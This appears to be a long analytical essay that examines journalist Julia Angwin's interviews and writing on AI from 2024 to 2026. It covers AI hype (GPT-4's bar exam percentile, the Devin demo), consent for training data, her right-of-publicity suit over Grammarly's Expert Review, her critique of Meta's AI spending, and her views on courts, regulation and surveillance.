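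Angwin's test is good evidence that systems already in use needed checking, but it gives no reason to think that talk of extinction stopped anyone from regulating them. In the same interview, she herself explained that the US had chosen not to regulate these companies. That choice goes back well before ChatGPT, and in 2021 she had complained to Zuckerman that no regulator audited Facebook.

People who want rules for future systems reply that waiting until a danger is visible may be too late. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024) that governments should prepare for the largest risks well before they appear, because AI may advance faster than institutions can respond. They also expected present harms to grow. Angwin had cited aviation to Zuckerman as an example of proper oversight, and it supports their case for acting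 early, because regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. Regulators would presumably treat a flying car the same way.

In three experiments with 10,800 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits (*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, 2025). The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This counts against the claim that warnings about catastrophe distract the public from immediate harms. It doesn't settle whether they distract lawmakers, who, unlike survey respondents, have to choose which concerns to spend limited time on.

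Lawmakers can regulate both software used in hiring and policing and the most powerful general-purpose models in one law. The European Parliament approved such a law, the AI Act, in the month of Angwin's interview.

### Generated text and the ingredients label

Angwin also objected to people talking about "AI" as if it were one thing. In a 2024 interview with The Journalist's Resource, *Proof News founder Julia Angwin on trust in journalism*, she compared this to calling trains, trucks and bicycles "transportation". Facial recognition estimates the probability that a photo matches one in a database. Statistical AI looks for patterns in data, for instance by fitting a line. Generative AI works from the probability that words belong together, so it can produce plausible sentences with "no relationship to the truth."

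Angwin used statistical tools "all the time", including regressions and decision trees, and asked statisticians to review the work before she published it. She did not expect Proof News ever to publish a headline or story written by generative AI, though its programmers could use an AI assistant to check their code. Her reason was that an editor has to know the facts already to catch mistakes in AI-written text, and so might as well write the sentence without the tool. During the election test, some answers had looked fine to her until an official said they were wrong.

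Her argument is strong for a news story full of unfamiliar facts, which takes almost as long to check as to report, but weaker for a headline, which an editor who has just read the story can check quickly. The distinction between types of AI is also a poor guide to risk. COMPAS was a statistical tool, and judges used its scores when deciding how long to imprison people. Angwin's regressions were trustworthy because she disclosed them and had experts review them, and researchers can do the same with generative AI. De la Fuente and colleagues used a language model to flag possible errors in the answers to ordinary voting questions before seven analysts coded the answers by hand. For the answers to misleading questions, they let a model do the coding, checked 5% of its work and judged it 92% to 100% accurate.

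Angwin's form of disclosure was the ingredients label, a box on every Proof News story that shows how the reporters did the work. She doubted that she could rebuild trust in large news institutions, so she wanted to earn readers' trust one story at a time. She took the idea partly from social media creators, who "don't assume anyone trusts them" and start with their evidence. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* has a label that lists its hypothesis, sample size, techniques, key findings and limitations. Readers can learn from the label alone that the sample was small and that little is known about how people use AI for election information.

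The label also exposes a weak hypothesis, that AI models "cannot consistently produce accurate, useful, and fair information" about elections and that this "presents risks to democracy". A few bad answers are enough to confirm the first claim, and rating answers, however many, cannot test whether democracy is at risk. A prediction that chatbots would make more mistakes than a search engine could have been proved wrong, and voters would have learned more from testing it.

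### The bar exam and Devin

In May 2024 Angwin published a New York Times essay, "Press Pause on the Silicon Valley Hype Machine". She wrote that AI could often produce a decent first draft, but correcting it took her almost as long as doing the work herself. That month she was a guest on Vox's podcast Today, Explained and on the radio programme On the Media. In *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, the On the Media reporter Micah Loewinger compared coverage of AI with earlier coverage of Uber. Journalists had repeated Uber's claim that its New York drivers typically made $90,000 a year. Uber later paid nearly $20 million to settle a federal complaint that it had exaggerated drivers' earnings.

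Angwin's first example was OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam. She said an MIT researcher had "basically reran the test" and found that it was really in the 48th percentile. The researcher, Eric Martínez, mainly changed the comparison group in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024). The original score of about the 90th percentile came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom were retaking it after failing in July. Martínez put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile among July test-takers, and estimated that it was in the 62nd among first-time test-takers and the 48th among people who passed.

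Angwin was right that OpenAI had chosen a flattering comparison, but she replaced it with the lowest of Martínez's overall estimates. She described the comparison group as people "who had passed it at the regular rate", which sounds like ordinary test-takers, so a listener could easily conclude that GPT-4 did worse than the average candidate. It actually scored close to the middle of those who qualified as lawyers, though even that may be generous, because Martínez questioned the marking of its essays. Angwin also complained that peer review had delayed the correction by a year, but Martínez had posted a draft in May 2023, two months after OpenAI's announcement, so reporters could have caught the problem much sooner.

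Her second example was Devin, which the startup Cognition had advertised as an AI software engineer. Hardly anyone outside the company could use it, but Wired and Bloomberg covered it enthusiastically based on the company's videos. Carl Brown, a programmer with 35 years' experience, repeated one of the filmed tasks in 36 minutes. The timestamps in the video showed that Devin had taken more than six hours, and Brown said that it had spent time fixing its own errors. The comparison is rough, because it covers only one task and the timestamps would include any pauses. Still, the video did not support the coverage, and any reporter could have read the timestamps.

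Steven Levy answered her essay in Wired with *It's Time to Believe the AI Hype* (2024). Angwin told Loewinger that its argument was "in the future I will be proven wrong because it will all get better." She added that technology companies said the same, and that she did not think journalists should predict the future. She said their role was to "assess the present and the recent past".

Angwin didn't always avoid predictions herself. In the same interview, she praised a tweet by Yann LeCun, then Meta's leading AI scientist, predicting that AI would need years to become as smart as a cat. She was more willing to expect progress when it would do harm. Two months earlier, she had told the Reuters Institute that AI-written misinformation was not yet very convincing but that she suspected it would improve.

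Angwin said the "existential question" about AI was "is it worth it?" She weighed its energy use, and its use of people's data without consent, against a system that "maybe sorts data better, writes an email for you". That understated what AI could do even in 2024, and coding agents can now do much more. The evaluator METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

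Levy was therefore right about where the technology was going, and Angwin's doubts about its usefulness now look mistaken. Her rule about testing claims still holds, because it doesn't depend on whether the technology is good or bad. A reporter following it would have found Devin slow in 2024 and would find its successors fast today. The rule also lets reporters consider the future more than she allowed in her answer to Wired, because they can test how fast models have improved recently.

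## Interviews on consent and the power of AI companies, 2024–2026

Angwin's 2024 interviews about AI's accuracy also covered how companies get the text they train it on. She told the Reuters Institute that she worried about "the commons being overgrazed by rapacious tech companies". A commons is a resource that a whole community shares. The usual example is a village pasture, which herders ruin because each gains by adding one more animal. Angwin had already used the image in a New York Times essay. "The Tragedy of the AI Commons", a September 2023 issue of her newsletter *Updates from Julia*, starts from an Atlantic investigation into what Meta had used to train its AI.

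### Who keeps writing for free

Angwin expected people's willingness to write web pages to run out, even though copying a page, unlike grazing a pasture, leaves it intact. She argued that if companies take and sell what volunteers share on Wikipedia, Reddit and the programming site Stack Overflow, the volunteers will have less reason to continue, and the only good information left will be behind paywalls. Anyone may republish Proof News' stories for free, but she told The Journalist's Resource that the thought of AI companies profiting from them made her feel like "an unpaid worker".

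Some of this has happened, though probably for another reason. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites, where fewer people could use ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had lost about 25% of its activity relative to the others. The simplest explanation is that programmers were asking the chatbot instead. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views on Wikipedia had also fallen, by about 8% in a year, and blamed AI answers and social media.

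The remedy depends on why contributors left. Asking for their consent or paying them might win back those who resent having their work copied, but it would do little to bring back those who no longer need to visit the site.

Angwin also expected search engines to keep readers from clicking through to news sites. In March 2024 she described Arc, a new browser that summarised news sites, and said Google was obviously going to do the same. Two months later, Google put AI summaries above its American search results.

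### Selling the archive

The Associated Press, Axel Springer, Vox Media and The Atlantic signed deals to let OpenAI use their archives, while The New York Times, which publishes Angwin's essays, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Angwin told the Reuters Institute that the deals were not worth it, considering how much the companies would gain from years of journalists' work. She thought the lawsuit would help all of journalism if it set a precedent and did not end in a settlement. On the podcast Machines Like Us that August, she compared the AI deals with publishers' earlier deals with social media companies, which had not lasted. Facebook started paying American publishers for a news tab in 2019 and told them in 2022 that it would stop.

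The case for licensing is that it guarantees a publisher will be paid, whereas a lawsuit could fail. An AI company may already have copied the archive, so a publisher that refuses to sell may end up with nothing. Few newsrooms could afford the $10.8 million that the Times spent on its AI litigation in 2024. Publishers can also do both, as the Times did in May 2025 when it licensed its articles to Amazon while still suing OpenAI.

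Anthropic has since agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had copied, according to *Objection to Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (Bishop, 2026). But a settlement sets no precedent, which is why Angwin had hoped the Times would not settle.

Neither approach necessarily helps the volunteers. Reddit sells Google and OpenAI access to its users' posts and sues companies that take them without paying, but it shares none of the licence fees with the people who wrote the posts. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that a Manhattan judge let most of one such suit proceed, against a company Reddit accuses of scraping its content for the AI firm Perplexity.

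### Grammarly's "Julia Angwin"

On 9 March 2026, Angwin read in Casey Newton's newsletter, Platformer, that the writing software Grammarly was offering editing advice under Newton's name and hers. Neither had agreed to it. She told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that the feature was "a deep fake of the mind", because it imitated her skill as an editor instead of her face or voice.

Her legal complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), describes how the feature worked. Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, launched Expert Review in August 2025 for customers on its $12-a-month plan. When a customer submitted a piece of writing, the software chose experts to match it. It then displayed the message "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and put short comments under her name beside the text, such as "Sharpen the opening". Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by her, with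 a button to insert sample wording.

A friend of Angwin's tried Grammarly on an article from The Markup about hospital websites that sent patients' information to Facebook. Under Angwin's name, Grammarly suggested opening with a made-up patient called Laura, who books an appointment online while the site passes her doctor's name and treatment to Facebook. In her newsletter *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (2026), Angwin called this deception. She said on the podcast that a journalist who took the advice would be fired.

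A friend suggested Angwin might have a legal claim, and "a few Google searches and AI summaries later" she found the right of publicity, a person's right to control commercial use of their name, image or likeness. She hired Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who had used her ProPublica reporting to sue technology companies over discriminatory advertising. They filed a proposed class action in federal court in New York on 11 March.

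*Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider, 2026) explains that copyright law covers copying someone's work, while publicity law covers using their identity. New York's statute, which is more than a century old, bars companies from using a living person's name for advertising or trade without written consent. California's common law requires the person to show that the company used their identity to its advantage without consent, and that this injured them. Angwin sued under both states' laws on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review had used without permission. The complaint estimates that there are at least hundreds of such people, and Romer-Friedman guessed tens of thousands.

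Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised but said the claims were "without merit". In Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026), he said that few people had used the feature and that the company had announced its withdrawal before Angwin sued. The announcement did come earlier the same day, so Newton's article and the criticism that followed it prompted the withdrawal. Mehrotra's main defence, which he gave on the podcast Decoder and Wilkins reports in *CEO Confronted Over Using AI to Clone Real People Without Their Consent*, was that Grammarly was attributing ideas to people, which requires using their names. He said that calling this impersonation was "quite a big stretch".

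Attribution would be a better defence if the advice had been Angwin's. A writing guide can credit Stephen King with something he said, but Grammarly credited Angwin with made-up advice that she would have rejected. The New York statute doesn't mention impersonation either. Low usage is more relevant to the damages. The complaint alleges that subscriptions including Expert Review brought in millions of dollars, but most customers presumably paid for Grammarly's other features, so it will be hard to work out how much the names earned.

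An earlier case in the same court helps Angwin. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Oetken (2025) considered two voice actors' claims that a company had sold AI clones of their voices. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), the judge let their New York publicity claims go ahead but dismissed the copyright claims over the cloned voices because the clones were new recordings. His decision doesn't bind other judges and left open whether the company was liable. Angwin's case went to another judge, John G. Koeltl, and Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed no ruling as of June.

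Other plaintiffs are making similar claims. Law360's *Spokeo Reaches $10M Settlement In Right Of Publicity Row* reports that a website reached a preliminary settlement with people whose details it had used in teaser profiles to sell subscriptions. In Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*, musicians accuse an AI music company of exploiting their identities.

Angwin wants a federal right of publicity. At least 25 states have publicity statutes, according to an extract from her New York Times essay quoted in Simple Justice's *It Ain't Me, Babe* (2026), but some protect only celebrities or cover only advertising. In another extract, published by FlowingData (2026), she objects to two bills in Congress. The No Fakes Act would ban unauthorised digital replicas of people but would not cover names in a text service like Grammarly. The other would protect names, but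 only those of student athletes.

A federal law would give people the same protection in every state. It would also need clear exceptions for news, biography and satire, which use people's names without permission and often make money, as Angwin's own reporting does. It would do little for the commons, because Grammarly could remove the names and sell the same advice, still using writers' work without asking them.

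### Meta's "decline"

In May 2026 Angwin published a New York Times essay called "Meta Is Dying. It's About Time". She defended it on 22 May in a call with The Capitol Forum, a policy news service, which published the call as *Transcript of Tech Policy Briefing Conference Call on Meta, AI Spending* (2026). Meta had just reported a small fall in daily users, its first, which reminded her of covering AOL in 2000, when it looked unstoppable but its core business was deteriorating. She said internet companies rarely collapse and instead become "zombies", like Yahoo.

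She argued that Facebook was losing users and making up for it by showing more ads to those who stayed. Meta was also borrowing to build AI that businesses buy, although it had always sold to consumers. Mark Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote, so nobody can remove him for his mistakes. Her figures are mostly close to numbers in Meta's financial reports, but several measure something other than what she said.

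| Angwin's figure | Meta's reports |
|---|---|
| More than $80 billion on the metaverse, 2021–2026 | $77 billion in operating losses at its virtual-reality and smart-glasses division, 2021–2025 |
| Almost $100 billion on AI, lost on the Llama model | $111 billion in capital spending for the whole company, 2024–2025 |
| At least $115 billion in a year on a new model | $115–135 billion forecast in January for the whole company's capital spending in 2026 |
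| Revenue per user up 27% "in one quarter" | Up 27% from the same quarter a year earlier |

Meta's capital spending goes mainly to data centres and servers, which also run the systems that choose posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta still had those data centres and servers when it moved on from Llama, so it did not lose $100 billion on that model. Angwin also said that Zuckerberg had spent $14 billion on "a team who's never built a model before". Most of that money bought a stake in Scale AI, a data-labelling company whose founder joined Meta to run its AI work. But Meta also hired researchers from OpenAI and Google, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT.

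Angwin described revenue per user as basically the number of ads each person sees, but it also depends on what advertisers pay for each ad. In 2025 Meta showed 12% more ads and charged 9% more for each, and a company with a failing product would struggle to do both.

Meta's results for the quarter are the best evidence against her. Revenue was 33% higher than a year earlier and daily users were up 4%. Daily users had dipped since December, which Meta attributed to internet disruptions in Iran and Russian restrictions on WhatsApp. Angwin inferred that Facebook itself must be shrinking because Instagram and WhatsApp were doing well, but outsiders cannot check this because Meta stopped publishing separate figures for Facebook in 2024. She also said Facebook still brought in the vast majority of the advertising revenue, but the research firm Emarketer had forecast that Instagram would account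 for just over half of Meta's US advertising revenue in 2025.

Her argument about AI was stronger. Microsoft, Google and Amazon can rent out computing power they don't need, and Meta had no comparable cloud business when she spoke. Meta's models have improved since but still trail the best. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 on its index of model intelligence, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Muse Ember scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task, and low cost may matter more to Meta than a top score because it gives AI away to billions of people.

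Meta may yet regret its spending, but it is growing too fast to resemble Yahoo. Angwin had told Loewinger two years earlier that journalists should assess the present and the recent past, but her essay was a forecast, which she said began with "a feeling of those vibes".

### Courts and Congress

Teddy Downey of The Capitol Forum asked whether Meta faced a copyright risk. Angwin said it faced the same risk as its rivals, because they had all trained on work taken without consent, and lawyers would have to argue over whether that was illegal. Two federal judges in California had already given partial answers in June 2025. One ruled that Anthropic could legally train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. The other ruled for Meta in a case about Llama, mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence that the training harmed the market for their books. Under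 these rulings, a company can lawfully train on a book without the author's consent, so authors have much less protection than Angwin wants.

She nevertheless saw the courts as the main outlet for public anger at large technology companies. People were turning to lawsuits, she said, because the companies had been unpopular with both parties for years and "Congress has failed to do anything". Her example was a test case over personal harm to users, which Meta had lost. She expected it to lead to a settlement on the scale of the tobacco industry's settlement of more than $200 billion.

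The record is more mixed than this. Angwin told Downey she was "crushed" by the Google search case, in which a judge found that Google had an illegal monopoly but declined to break it up, partly because he expected competition from AI. Meta won its own antitrust case in 2025. In October 2026 a judge dismissed two lawsuits accusing Google of using AI summaries to take traffic from websites (Campbell, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic*). But in 2025 Congress did pass the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent.

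Courts also cannot provide most of what Angwin asked for. She wanted a federal privacy law, published audits of the harm platforms do, outside inspectors to check those audits, and a way for users to appeal when something goes wrong. She compared the inspectors to the Environmental Protection Agency, which collects companies' pollution reports and also takes its own measurements. A court can order one company to change, usually after the harm is done, but only legislators can set up such an agency. She also favoured linked social networks, such as Mastodon, that would let people move between them without losing their friends.

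Angwin proposed calling the big technology companies "big media", because their power comes from deciding what information people see. At a new Harvard centre, she plans to track which stories spread on YouTube and similar platforms, so that researchers would notice if a platform began suppressing some of them under political pressure. The project resembles her Facebook audits and has the same weakness. A drop in views could mean that a platform suppressed a story or that people lost interest in it, and the platforms keep to themselves the audience data that would help researchers tell which.

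### "The wrong threat model"

Political pressure is also the subject of *On Courage*, the book about dissidents that Angwin published with Ami Fields-Meyer in June 2026. In Molloy's *We were already dissidents*, Angwin says that her threat model, her judgement about which dangers were likely enough to prepare for, had centred on corporate data collection. The morning after the 2024 presidential election, she decided that she "had the wrong threat model" and needed to think more about authoritarian government.

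Angwin told Molloy that her 2014 book on surveillance, *Dragnet Nation*, had been too mild. "My predictions were under-paranoid," she said, and things were now worse than the book's most dire scenario. The book had concluded that individuals could not protect themselves alone, and she had hoped for a comprehensive privacy law. She no longer expected one, telling Molloy, "This isn't going to be a legislative solution." Only weeks earlier, she had told The Capitol Forum that such a law was the bare minimum the country needed. She may still have wanted the law but stopped counting on it.

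Angwin had hoped that dissidents would teach her "spycraft". She still recommends encrypted messaging, but told Downey that encryption and disposable phones offer limited protection from a government with drones and facial recognition. More than 100 interviews persuaded her that people are safest when others will speak up for them, and she started a group chat for her neighbours. Yellin reports the same advice in *Julia Angwin on How People Find Courage in Hard Times*.

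The interviews are good evidence of what dissidents value, but they cannot show how much encryption helped, because sources it kept hidden would be harder to find. Her old threat model was more accurate than she suggests. American agencies buy location data that companies collected for advertising, so giving companies less data also gives the government less. Some legislation has passed, though not in Congress. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to tell every registered data broker to delete their information through one state website.
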